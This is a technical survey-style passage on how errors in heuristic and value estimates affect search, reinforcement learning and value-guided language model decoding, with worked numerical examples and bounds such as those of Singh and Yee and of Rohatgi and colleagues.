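All of these results hold only if an open node on an optimal path remains until the search stops. Beam search can delete such nodes because it keeps only the k best-ranked candidates at each depth. Developers also apply it to partial answers from language models, ranking them by a verifier's scores.

Beam search can miss the lowest-cost route even when the heuristic is admissible. If h(A) is corrected to 1 and h(B) is lowered to 0 in the same graph, neither estimate is too high, and f(A) = 2 and f(B) = 1.5. A* expands B first and finds the route of cost 3, then expands A because 2 is less than 3. It returns the lowest-cost route after one unnecessary expansion. A beam with k = 1 keeps B, deletes A and returns the route of cost 3.

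The loss from beam search has no bound like ε or w. If the edge from B to G cost 100, h(B) = 0 would still be admissible, and the beam would return a path of cost 101.5 when one of cost 2 exists. Underestimates can therefore change the path that beam search returns, whereas they only slow A* down. A wider beam makes this less likely, and k = 2 prevents it in this graph.

Some deletions are harmless. If the program has a complete path of cost 3 and h is admissible, it can discard any node with an f of 3 or more, because no path through that node can cost less than 3. Memory-limited versions of A* also drop nodes when space runs out, but they record how promising the dropped branches were so they can return to them.

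### Learning search and the state nobody visits

A* plans a complete route before the first move, which takes too long for a robot or game character that has to react immediately. Korf's Learning Real-Time A*, or LRTA* (1990), alternates between moving and correcting the heuristic. *On Backtracking in Real-time Heuristic Search* (2009) describes a basic version in which the agent in state s computes c(s, s′) + h(s′) for every neighbor s′. The agent moves to the neighbor with the lowest sum, and if that sum is higher than h(s), it raises h(s) to match. It keeps the corrected values for later trips.

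On the original graph, with h(A) = 3, the agent at S compares 1 + 3 = 4 through A with 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 through B. It moves to B and raises h(S) from 2 to 3. At B the only sum is 1.5 + 0, which equals h(B), so h(B) stays the same. Every later trip begins with the same comparison, so the agent never visits A and never corrects h(A). Its values look settled because each visited state's value is consistent with its successor's, and h(S) = 3 is the true distance to the goal along the route the agent keeps taking.

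An error in the other direction, where h is too low, corrects itself. With h(A) = 1 and h(B) = 0, the agent compares 2 with 1.5 and goes to B, where it raises h(B) to 1.5. On the next trip it compares 2 with 3 and takes the route through A from then on. The agent is drawn to a state whose value is too optimistic and can discover the mistake there, but a value that is too pessimistic can keep it away. Results that favor underestimates of reward mostly concern learners that cannot test an estimate by acting on it.

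The convergence theorem for LRTA* requires that no initial value overestimate the remaining cost. If the graph is also finite with positive costs, the goal can be reached from every state, and the agent breaks ties at random, then repeated trips bring the values on every optimal path to the exact remaining costs. The theorem does not guarantee this for states off those paths.

If the initial values are admissible, repeated trips eventually follow a cheapest path. Updates never turn an admissible value into an overestimate, because the lowest c(s, s′) + h(s′) cannot exceed the lowest c(s, s′) + h*(s′), which is h*(s). Since the values only rise and cannot exceed h*, there is eventually a trip on which none of them changes. On that trip, h(s) is at least c(s, s′) + h(s′) at each step, and adding up the steps shows that h at the start is at least the cost of the trip. But h at the start is also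 at most the cost of the cheapest path, so the trip must be a cheapest one. In the failing example, this last inequality does not hold, because h(S) settled at 3 while the cheapest path costs 2.

Real-time dynamic programming, which Barto, Bradtke and Singh presented in 1995, extends the method to actions with random results. The agent replaces h(s′) with its average over the possible next states and otherwise proceeds as before. If the initial values are admissible, the agent's choices become optimal in the states that matter from a fixed start, although some states may never be updated enough for their values to be accurate. *Solving Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems with RTDP* notes that the algorithm converges only in the limit.

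On the deterministic graph it behaves like LRTA* and never visits A. Random outcomes can lead the agent to A by accident. Suppose an attempt to reach B ends in A one time in ten. The agent still prefers B at first, with an estimated cost of 1.5 + 0.9·1.5 + 0.1·3 = 3.15 against 4 for A. Eventually it lands in A and, if the update can lower values as well as raise them, reduces h(A) to 1. Heading for A then has an estimated cost of 2, against 2.95 for B, so the agent switches. Q-learning's requirement that the agent keep trying every action in every state provides the same protection by design.

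An agent can still reach the goal when its initial heuristic values are inadmissible. Korf proved that RTA*, the single-trip version of LRTA*, finds a solution to any solvable problem whatever the initial values. Shimbo and Ishida (2000) proved the corresponding result for Moving-Target Search, a relative of LRTA* in which the goal moves. They also gave a proof of LRTA*'s convergence that does not require consistency.

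Shimbo and Ishida also bound the final path cost for weighted LRTA*, which starts from deliberately inflated values. If every initial value is at most 1 + ε times the true one, the final path costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The earlier argument still applies because updates also keep the values within this looser limit. In the example, h(A) is three times its true value, so the bound allows a cost of 6, and the agent's final path costs 3. Larger values of ε make the agent converge faster and store fewer values because it explores fewer alternatives.

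### When looking further ahead makes the choice worse

A program that cannot search to the end of a game can look a few moves ahead and apply its estimate there. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed that searching deeper can increase the effect of errors in the estimate, even though the estimate then covers less of the future. Researchers call this lookahead pathology.

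Nau studied a game by Judea Pearl that starts from a board of squares, each marked 1 with probability 0.382 and 0 otherwise. Two players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half. If the last square is a 1, the player who moved last wins. The program estimated the value of a position by counting its 1s. It searched with minimax, which works backwards from these estimates, assuming each player chooses their best move.

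Nau built an "incremental" game with the same moves and evaluation as Pearl's game but a different board. Nau assigned +1 or −1 at random to each branch of the game tree and made a final square a 1 if the numbers on the path to it had a positive sum. Neighboring positions therefore tended to have similar values, whereas in Pearl's game those values were independent. The table gives the probability of a correct choice 12 moves from the end, when one of the two available moves wins and the other loses.

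| Search depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3% | 87.2% |
| 4 | 61.1% | 92.0% |
| 7 | 59.9% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 98.0% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, the program did barely better than chance when it looked ten moves ahead, and an eleventh move made it perfect because the search then reached the outcome. Its choices had become worse with depth even though deeper searches used better estimates. Three moves from the end, the same count of 1s picked the right move 94.7 percent of the time even at depth 1. Each level of minimax takes a maximum or minimum of uncertain numbers, which tends to select those with extreme errors. Nau suspected that games such as chess, where deeper search had made programs stronger, avoid this problem because neighboring positions are similar.

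In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues later found that lookahead pathology, in which searching deeper leads to worse decisions, is most pronounced when a game offers many moves, neighboring positions differ in value, and the heuristic has few distinct levels. It was not widespread in real games, but it occurred in parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah.

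Monte Carlo tree search values a position by averaging the evaluations below it instead of by minimax. Its most popular form, UCT, adds a bonus for rarely tried moves, scaled by a constant c. With unlimited search, UCT finds the best move, but Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found that more search can make its choices worse before that point. They generated 500 artificial games for each setting and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 iterations. In a winning position, one move always preserved the win, and every other move lost it with a probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 1, accuracy fell with more search in every setting they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a large c, and at 0.5 it hardly happened at all.

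They also proved that pathology can occur at a critical rate of 1 even when the value of every position is exactly right. In their model with two moves per position, suppose the player to move can win from one position and must lose from another. Two moves later, 75 percent of the positions below the first are wins for that player, compared with 50 percent below the second. The figures are 69 and 63 percent after four moves, and 67 and 66 percent after six. An average over a deep, evenly explored tree can hardly distinguish the two original positions, because it includes the results of mistakes that good players would avoid. The theorem requires a very large exploration constant to force such even exploration, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 nodes, but the experiments showed pathology at much lower settings.

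It is not known whether this matters in real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates above 0.9 for 40 to 50 percent of sampled chess positions, but they did not test whether UCT becomes pathological in chess. On Pearl's game, where minimax is pathological, UCT showed little or no pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against search effort in one's own application before relying on more search.

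Pathfinding gives the clearest practical case of deeper search producing longer paths. Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much*, ran 1,000 problems on five maps from a commercial computer game, using a relative of LRTA* that looks d moves ahead and then makes all d moves before searching again. In 92.8 percent of the problems, raising d by one move lengthened the path at least once between d = 1 and d = 10. Most of this came from making several moves between searches. When the agent searched again after every move, the share fell to 39.8 percent, and the paths at depths above 1 were 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter.

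Part of the remaining problem is that the heuristic was admissible. An agent that picks the state with the lowest estimate tends to pick one whose true cost is much higher, and a deeper search offers more such states. Luštrek and Bulitko tested this by making each estimate too high by the amount it had previously been too low. The share of pathological problems fell only to 86.2 percent, and severe cases became more common, but the paths were 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter and nearly optimal. They constructed these estimates using the true distances, which a real planner would not have. The result is consistent with the theorem for A*, because A* keeps searching until no optimistic estimate could still lead to a cheaper path, while an agent with limited lookahead acts on such estimates before checking them.

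## Bounds on the error when an estimate replaces future reward

An agent that looks a few steps ahead and uses V̂ to estimate all later reward can lose reward permanently, because it may never observe the rewards that V̂ estimates incorrectly. The loss is still bounded if V̂ is close to the true optimal value V* in every state.

### Acting greedily on an estimate

Suppose that V̂ is within ε of V* everywhere, and that the agent always picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus γ times the average V̂ of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that its expected return from any state is below the optimum by at most

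2γε / (1 − γ)

The proof starts from the state with the largest loss, L. The greedy action there scored at least as well as the optimal one under V̂. The estimate can overrate what follows the greedy action by at most γε and underrate what follows the optimal action by at most the same amount, so taking the greedy action once and acting optimally afterwards loses at most 2γε. The agent instead continues with its own policy, which loses at most L more from the next state, discounted by γ. Therefore L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

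With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the numerator is 0.0198 and the bound is 1.98, or 198 times the error. How much this matters depends on the scale of the rewards. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, and a loss of 1.98 is minor. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound adds no information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same calculation as a 1 percent value error causing at most a 198 percent policy error, and calls the bound pessimistic but finite.

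A two-state example reaches the bound exactly. In state x the agent can leave for state y, where all further rewards are zero, or stay in x and receive a reward of −0.0198. Leaving is optimal, so V* is 0 in both states. Let V̂(x) = 0.01 and V̂(y) = −0.01. Leaving then scores 0.99 × (−0.01) = −0.0099, and staying scores −0.0198 + 0.0099 = −0.0099. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, it faces the same choice at the next step and keeps staying forever, so errors of only 0.01 in V̂ lead to a total discounted loss of 1.98.

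Singh and Yee point out that even a small loss can mean failure at the task. With γ = 0.7 and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 20 steps away, an agent that never gets there loses less than 0.001 of discounted return.

The bound also requires ε, which a developer cannot compute without knowing V*. A developer can instead measure δ, the largest difference between V̂ at a state and the value that one step of lookahead gives for it. Since ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), measuring δ gives a usable but much weaker bound. At γ = 0.99, a δ of 0.01 guarantees only that ε is at most 1 and the loss at most 198. Singh and Yee refer to tighter bounds of this kind.

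Planning further ahead tightens the bound. If the agent plans d moves with an exact model and carries them all out before consulting V̂ again, each block of d moves acts like one step with discount γᵈ, and the bound becomes 2γᵈε/(1 − γᵈ). For d = 10 and the same γ and ε, it falls from 1.98 to 0.19. The cases in which deeper search made choices worse are consistent with this result, because the actual loss can rise while staying below a falling bound. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the analysis to planners whose model of the environment is also inexact. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the one-step bound for agents that judge uncertain outcomes by a measure of risk instead of their average.

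### When the error changes nothing

If the penalty for staying in x had been 0.02 instead of 0.0198, the agent would have left at once and lost nothing. The threshold depends on the action gap, the difference between the true values of the best and second-best actions in a state. If the estimated value of every action is off by less than half the gap, the best action still has the highest estimate. With true values of 10 and 8, for example, errors below 1 keep the first estimate above 9 and the second below 9. When the errors come from V̂ at the next state, discounting shrinks them to at most γε, so the agent still picks the best action wherever the gap exceeds 2γε, which was exactly the gap in x.

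Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used this to explain why agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still poor. He studied problems with two actions and assumed that small gaps are rare, meaning that the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, with ζ ≥ 0. If action values are off by at most ε, the agent can choose the wrong action only in states with a gap of at most 2ε, and it loses at most 2ε each time. Multiplying these two limits gives a bound on the loss proportional to ε^(1+ζ). With ζ = 1, halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter. In a simulated random walk over 500 states with γ = 0.95, the value error after k rounds of computation shrank like γ^k, while the loss shrank roughly like γ^(1.85k).

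The theorem also requires that the agent's policy not concentrate on states that an optimal policy rarely reaches, because it measures how common small gaps are only among the states that the optimal policy visits. The constant in the bound grows with the mismatch between the states the two policies visit, and it can be infinite.

Random errors reduce reward most when they are similar in size to the gap in value between actions. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) explains that the agent rarely picks the wrong action when the gap is much larger than the error, and loses little reward by doing so when the gap is much smaller. But learning can spread a bias from state to state, and then even a clearly inferior action can appear best if it leads to states whose values are badly overestimated. *Increasing the Action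 Gap* (2015) changes the learning rule to widen the learned gaps while keeping the optimal policy the same, so errors are less likely to change the greedy choice.

More training does not remove a lasting error that exceeds the threshold. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) analyzes agents that learn state values and choose actions with a predictive model. Kolomeytsev derives a similar power law for the loss from wrong choices and proves that its exponent cannot be improved. The paper also constructs a case in which errors in the action scores keep the policy's loss above zero.

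### Replacing part of the future

A learner does not have to choose between observed rewards and an estimate. Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, the subject of Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, blends them. The developer supplies a heuristic h(s), a guess at V*(s), and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the inverse temperature in diffusion papers). The agent then trains on a modified problem:

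new reward = r + (1 − λ)γ·h(s′)

new discount = λγ

The value of moving to s′ becomes γ times a weighted average of the heuristic h, with weight 1 − λ, and what the agent actually achieves from s′, with weight λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the original problem, while at λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and uses h as the estimate of all later reward. For values of λ between 0 and 1, rewards far in the future matter less than in the original problem, so the agent needs less experience to learn. With γ = 0.99, lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 reduces the effective horizon 1/(1 − λγ) from 100 steps to about 17.

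Cheng and colleagues show that the modified problem is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the discount reduced from γ to λγ. Shaping with the original discount γ doesn't change the optimal policy, so all the bias comes from shortening the horizon.

They split a policy's shortfall in the original problem into two parts:

V*(start) − V^π(start) = regret + bias

The regret is zero if the policy π is optimal for the modified problem, and more training can reduce it. The bias comes from solving the wrong problem. Writing Ṽ* for the optimal value in the modified problem, it is

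bias = V*(start) − Ṽ*(start) + [γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ)]·average of (h(s′) − Ṽ*(s′))

where the average runs over the states that π moves to. Adding the same constant to h everywhere does not change the result.

If h is within ε of V* after the best such constant shift, an intermediate line of their proof simplifies to

bias ≤ 2(1 − λ)γε/(1 − γ)

At λ = 0 this is Singh and Yee's bound, and at λ = 1 it is zero. For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.95, it is about 0.1 instead of 1.98. (The corollary that Cheng and colleagues state is looser and does not vanish at λ = 1.)

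### Why this method favors underestimates

The direction and location of the error matter as well as its size. Cheng and colleagues also bound the bias by (1 − λ)γ times the sum of two discounted totals. One adds up V* − h, the amount by which h underestimates, over the states that an optimal policy visits. The other adds up h − Ṽ* over the states that the learned policy visits. Underestimates therefore increase the bound only at states on the optimal policy's path, while overestimates can do so at any state the agent might reach.

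Take a choice between two states, G and B, which pay 2 and 1.5 on the next step and then end the run. With γ = 0.9, going to G is worth 1.8 and going to B is worth 1.35. Set λ = 0.5 and let the heuristic be wrong by 2 in one place:

| Error in h | Modified value of G | Modified value of B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 1.35 | G |
| B too low | 1.80 | 0.45 | G |
| B too high | 1.80 | 2.25 | B |
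| G too low | 0.90 | 1.35 | B |
| G too high | 2.70 | 1.35 | G |

With only two states, overestimates and underestimates do equal harm. But a realistic problem has few states on the best route and very many off it, and the agent can be drawn to any state off that route whose value is overestimated. When B's value is overestimated, the agent keeps choosing B until λ rises above 0.75.

Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if, in every state, some action has an immediate reward plus discounted next heuristic value of at least h(s):

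max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ·average of h(s′) ] ≥ h(s)

One step of lookahead can then always match the heuristic's estimate. The exact value function of any policy is improvable, however poor the policy, and so is h = 0 when rewards are never negative. An improvable heuristic never exceeds Ṽ*, so the total for overestimates adds no positive bias, and only underestimates on the optimal route can add any. A heuristic that never exceeds V* can still fail to be improvable, for example if it is correct in one state but far too low in all the states that follow.

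This is the opposite of the advice for heuristic search, where optimism is safe because A* finds the true length of an overrated route before accepting it. An agent trained at a fixed λ below 1 receives the inflated h(s′) as reward on every visit, and nothing it observes lowers that reward. Pessimism also suits heuristics learned from recorded data. An algorithm that assigns low values where it has little data can still produce a good heuristic, provided the data cover the states an optimal policy visits.

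A chain of ten states illustrates how a poor policy can supply a good heuristic. The optimal policy always moves right, through a penalty, but a small reward lies nearby on the left. At λ = 0.5 and h = 0, the agent learned a shortsighted policy. With a random policy's values as the heuristic, it learned the optimal policy, even though the random policy earned less from the starting state than the shortsighted one. The random policy's values rose and fell along the chain as V* did. The shortsighted policy's values failed as a heuristic at λ = 0.5 and worked only as λ approached 1.

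In practice, the method raises λ during training so that the bias fades. Cheng and colleagues tested it on simulated robots with 30 random seeds per setting. On a reaching task with sparse rewards, a heuristic based on the distance to the target made learning much faster, while ordinary training and potential-based shaping both performed poorly. The gain was minor on one of the four other tasks, and on another the method may have settled on a worse solution. On the hopping robot, the best schedule kept λ near 0.95 throughout, and values above 0.98 performed worse, because with limited training a permanently biased problem gave better results than one closer to the original.

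### A critic as baseline and as substitute

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, often use a learned value estimate called a critic. They change the policy's parameters in the direction

average of Σ Ψ_t · ∇log π(a_t | s_t)

where ∇log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction that makes the action taken at time t more likely, and the weight Ψ_t measures how well things went afterwards. The simplest weight is the return observed from time t onwards.

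Subtracting V̂(s_t) from that return leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged for any V̂. The action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π over actions is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a number that does not depend on the action. Suppose a policy with one adjustable parameter picks two actions with probability 1/2 each, ∇log π is +0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other, and their returns are 1 and 0. Without a baseline, the two possible samples of the gradient are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, both samples are 0.25, so there is no noise. With a baseline of 100, the samples are −49.5 and 50, which still average 0.25, but estimating that average would take far more samples.

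Replacing the return with a critic's estimate can bias the gradient. If the critic values the states after the two actions at 0.2 and 0.6, when the true values are 1 and 0, the average gradient becomes 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.1. Training then favors the worse action, and more samples don't correct the error. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, consider bias more harmful than noise because, even with unlimited samples, it can lead an algorithm to a solution that is not a local optimum.

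Their method, generalized advantage estimation, controls how much the critic is used in this second way. It starts from the one-step error

δ_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

and uses the weighted sum

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

as the weight Ψ_t. Collecting the terms in V̂ separates the critic's two uses:

Â_t = −V̂(s_t) + Σ (γλ)ˡ·[ r_{t+l} + (1 − λ)γ·V̂(s_{t+l+1}) ], with l running from 0 upwards

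The leading term is a baseline and adds no bias. The bracket is the modified reward of heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, with the critic as the heuristic. At λ = 1 the critic drops out of the bracket, so even a bad critic adds no bias. At λ = 0 the estimate is the single error δ_t, which has little noise but depends entirely on the critic's value for the next state. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that value has a weight of about 0.05. The rest of the critic's weight falls on later states, which a single action often influences less.

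The other parameter, γ, sets how far ahead rewards count. Schulman and colleagues want to maximize the undiscounted total, so any γ below 1 causes bias even with a perfect critic. It leaves out effects that take much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps. A λ below 1 causes bias only if the critic is wrong, and they suggest this is why the best λ was lower than the best γ in their experiments. For a simulated two-legged walker, the best settings were γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. They found the one-step estimate, λ = 0, too biased to work well, though they note that other researchers had made one-step estimates work on smaller control problems. When they trained a robot to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well.

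The baseline guarantee assumes that the critic was not fitted to the returns it is subtracted from, so Schulman and colleagues update the policy before the critic. A critic fitted perfectly to the latest data would make every δ zero, and the policy would stop learning.

### Maximizing over noisy estimates

Estimates that are right on average can still produce a bias when the learner takes their maximum. Q-learning takes the maximum of the next state's Q-values at every update, and an action is more likely to have the largest estimate if its error is positive. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) describes the result as estimating the expected maximum instead of the maximum expected value.

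Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much taking the maximum overestimates value when n equally good actions have independent errors, uniform between −ε and ε. The average overestimate is ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), or 0.067 for five actions and ε = 0.1. This can change the ranking of actions because the overestimate is not the same in every state. For example, a state with five such actions, all worth 0, would on average look better than a state with one action known to be worth 0.05.

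Repeated updates pass these errors backwards and can compound them. In one of Thrun and Schwartz's experiments, learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1. They also derived conditions under which Q-learning should fail to find the best path. To avoid this when the goal is 60 steps away, its reward is 1, and each state has five actions, the noise must stay below 0.0094. This assumes the worst case, where the actions are equally good and the errors never average out. When values are stored in a table, a suitably falling learning rate averages out the noise, but a neural network may retain some error however long it trains, in which case the overestimation also remains.

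Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, trains two estimates on different experience. One selects the action that looks best, and the other supplies its value. If their errors are independent, the second estimate does not tend to overrate the action that the first one overrated. This corrects the overestimate in the value that the learner passes back to earlier states, but the first estimate can still select the wrong action. When it does, the value passed back is on average below the true maximum, so double estimators can underestimate.

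*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) adapted the method to neural networks as Double DQN, which selects an action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. The two have similar errors, so the correction is incomplete. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN overestimated in all but one of 57 Atari games. They trained two estimates that shared most of one network, which reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Two fully separate networks often underestimated, and they outperformed Double DQN by 23 percent overall, compared with 31 percent for the shared network. In a test on 11 games, giving each estimate in the shared network its own store of experience brought overestimation closer to zero but slightly lowered scores. Each estimate then learned from only half the data, and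 a greedy agent benefits from more accurate values only if they improve its ranking of the actions.

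## What a language model optimizes when each token is weighted by an imperfect value

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value is unaffected by errors too small to change the order of the actions. A guided language model instead samples tokens in proportion to their weights, so any error that differs between candidate tokens changes their probabilities. This can happen at every position, and the combined effect on whole texts has an exact formula.

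### The implied reward

The formula is simpler in terms of weights than in terms of values. Let W be the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of a prefix. It equals exp(V/β), where V is the soft value, and exact guidance multiplies each token's probability by it. Let Ŵ = exp(V̂/β) be an estimate of W. At a prefix p, the guided model then draws token a with probability

π_ref(a | p)·Ŵ(p, a) / N(p)

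where N(p) is the base model's average of Ŵ(p, a) over all possible next tokens. Dividing by N(p) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The probability of a whole text y is the product of these factors. Write p_h for the first h of its H tokens, so that p₀ is the prompt alone and p_H is the finished text. Then

π̂(y) = π_ref(y) · [Ŵ(p₁)/N(p₀)] · [Ŵ(p₂)/N(p₁)] ⋯ [Ŵ(p_H)/N(p_{H−1})]

Every prefix between the prompt and the finished text contributes Ŵ(p_h) to one bracket and N(p_h) to the next. Pairing the two gives

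π̂(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) / constant

r̂(y) = β·log Ŵ(y) − β·Σ log( N(p_h) / Ŵ(p_h) ), with h running from 1 to H − 1

This is the formula for the target distribution with r̂ in place of r, so the guided model exactly maximizes the objective J for the implied reward r̂. Each term of the sum compares the estimate at a prefix with the average estimate one token later. If the later average is higher, the estimate at the prefix was too low relative to it, so the sampler produces that prefix too rarely and every text that begins with it loses implied reward. If the later average is lower, those texts gain implied reward.

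The formula is useful because it shows which prefixes cause the distortion. The existence of such a reward tells us little, since any distribution π over texts that the base model can write is optimal for the reward β·log(π/π_ref). In the earlier two-token example, guidance by the average reward gave Ŵ = 3 after a first *a*, while the average one token later was 5. The reward for each text beginning with *a* therefore falls by log(5/3) = 0.51, from 2.20 to 1.69 for *aa* and from 0 to −0.51 for *ab*. After a first *b*, both numbers are 4, so the rewards stay the same. The four weights become 5.4, 0.6, 4 and 4, which gives *aa* the probability shown in the table, 5.4/14 = 0.386.

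The formula also explains a bias in locally constrained decoding, which Rohatgi and colleagues describe as the dominant way to make a model obey a hard rule. At each step, the method forbids tokens that would break the rule and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This is equivalent to setting Ŵ to 1 for a prefix that has obeyed the rule so far and to 0 otherwise. N(p) is then the share of the base model's probability that falls on permitted tokens, and −β·log N(p) is a bonus for passing through prefixes where that share is small. Suppose two permitted texts are equally likely under the base model, but one passes through a point where only 1 percent of the probability was on permitted tokens. The sampler produces that text 100 times as often as the other, though the target makes them equally likely. When Rohatgi and colleagues asked for a sentence without the letter "e", one output of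 this method had a character who "wants to buy two hamburgars". Once a text reaches a word whose normal spelling needs an "e", rescaling can make an otherwise very unlikely misspelling probable.

### Consistent estimates

An estimate is consistent if Ŵ(p) = N(p) at every prefix. Each ratio in the sum is then 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the implied reward reduces to β·log Ŵ(y), which depends only on the estimate's score for the finished text. If a consistent estimate scores all finished texts correctly, working backwards from the end shows that its earlier estimates are correct too. But a consistent estimate can still be inaccurate. For example, setting Ŵ = 1 everywhere is consistent and leaves the base model unchanged.

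Rohatgi and colleagues prove that consistency stops errors from growing with length. If Ŵ is within a factor κ of W at every prefix, they bound the shortfall in J by 2Hβ·log κ for an arbitrary estimate. The same steps give 2β·log κ for a consistent one. If the soft values are off by at most 0.01 and the text has 1,000 tokens, the bounds are 20 and 0.02. The factor H comes from the implied reward, which sums one term for nearly every token, and the ratio N(p)/Ŵ(p) in each term can differ from 1 by a factor of κ².

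A developer can guarantee consistency by deriving the estimate from a second language model π̃:

Ŵ(p, a) = Ŵ(p)·π̃(a | p)/π_ref(a | p)

The average of π̃/π_ref over next tokens drawn from the base model is the sum of π̃'s probabilities, which is 1, so the estimate is consistent however badly π̃ has learned its task. Guidance with this estimate samples from π̃. Rohatgi and colleagues call the estimate an implicit value function and note that it may be harder to learn. An explicit value function, a network trained by regression to predict values directly, has no particular reason to be consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues offer their result as an explanation for earlier evidence that implicit values guide individual tokens better than explicit ones.

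Training a reward model on unfinished answers doesn't ensure consistency either. Rashid and colleagues did this by giving each prefix the "preferred" or "rejected" label of the complete answer it came from. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores is the log-odds that an answer beginning with the first would be preferred to one beginning with the second. Those odds depend on the answers in the preference data, so the score is not the soft value under the base model. Rashid and colleagues prove that guidance with these scores gives each next token a probability proportional to a ratio of two optimal policies, one for prefixes of length i and one for prefixes of length i − 1. If the scores were consistent, both policies would come from a single distribution and the ratio would be an ordinary conditional probability. In general the policies conflict, so the sampler does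 not match the optimum for any one length. Rashid and colleagues argue that none of these optima is necessarily better than the others, but a developer who wants the target distribution for complete answers needs the full-length one. The sum in r̂ measures how far the sampler departs from that optimum.

### A small bonus for one letter

Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which small errors add up. The base model writes H letters, choosing *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability each time, and a text passes if it contains no *c*. The target is uniform over all H-letter texts made of *a* and *b*. The true weight of a prefix of h letters with no *c* is (2/3)^(H−h), the probability that the remaining letters also contain no *c*. The estimated weight is exact unless the prefix ends in *a*, in which case it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε.

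At each step, the guided model picks *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.524. Over 1,000 letters, the expected number of *a*s rises from 500 to about 524, with a standard deviation of about 16. The probability of getting at least 512 *a*s is 23 percent under the target and 78 percent under the guided model.

The difference between these two percentages is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here it is about 0.55, where 1 means the distributions do not overlap. It is 0.06 for texts of 10 letters and 0.19 for texts of 100. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it levels off near 1. In this example, the constant of proportionality is about 0.2 while the distance is small.

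The model optimizes the implied reward, which gains β·log(1 + ε) for every *a*, or 0.095β at ε = 0.1. A text of 1,000 *a*s therefore has an implied reward 95β higher than a text of 1,000 *b*s, even though the two have the same true reward and no single estimate is off by more than 10 percent. By contrast, a consistent estimate with errors of at most 10 percent could change the probability of any text by at most a factor of 1.1², or 1.21, which keeps the total variation distance below 0.1 at any length.

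The loss in J also grows in proportion to length, but it is much smaller than the general bound. The KL divergence from the target is about 0.0011 per letter, so the loss over 1,000 letters is 1.13β, compared with a bound of 191β. For small ε, the loss per letter is roughly βε²/8, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

Some texts are affected far more than this average suggests. Half of the target's probability lies on texts with no more than about H/2 *a*s. At 1,000 letters, the guided model gives each of these texts at most 32 percent of its target probability. At 10,000 letters, it gives each at most about 1/85,000 of its target probability, so drawing more samples and keeping the best would rarely recover a typical text from that half of the target.

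### An estimate that arrives one token late

In Rohatgi and colleagues' second example, the base model writes H random digits, each 0 or 1, and the reward is the fraction of 1s. With β = 1/H, the target picks 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73, at every position. The estimate for each prefix is the true weight of the prefix one token shorter:

Ŵ(p_h) = W(p_{h−1})

All candidates for the next digit now receive the same weight, because the estimate does not yet take that digit into account. Rescaling cancels this weight, so the guided model is identical to the base model. Its expected reward is 0.50, compared with 0.73 for the target. After subtracting the KL penalty, the guided model still scores 0.50 and the target scores 0.62.

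In the implied reward, N(p_h) equals W(p_h), so each ratio is W(p_h)/W(p_{h−1}). The sum of their logarithms telescopes and cancels the score of the finished text, leaving only a constant. This holds for any reward and any base model, so a delay of one token removes all the steering.

The errors in this example are small on the value scale. Ŵ is always within a factor of 1.86 of W, so V̂ is off by at most 0.62/H. For a text of 1,000 digits, that is at most about 0.0006 on a reward that ranges from 0 to 1. Yet low average error on this scale is poor evidence that an estimate will guide well, because guidance depends on how the estimate differs between candidate tokens at the same position.

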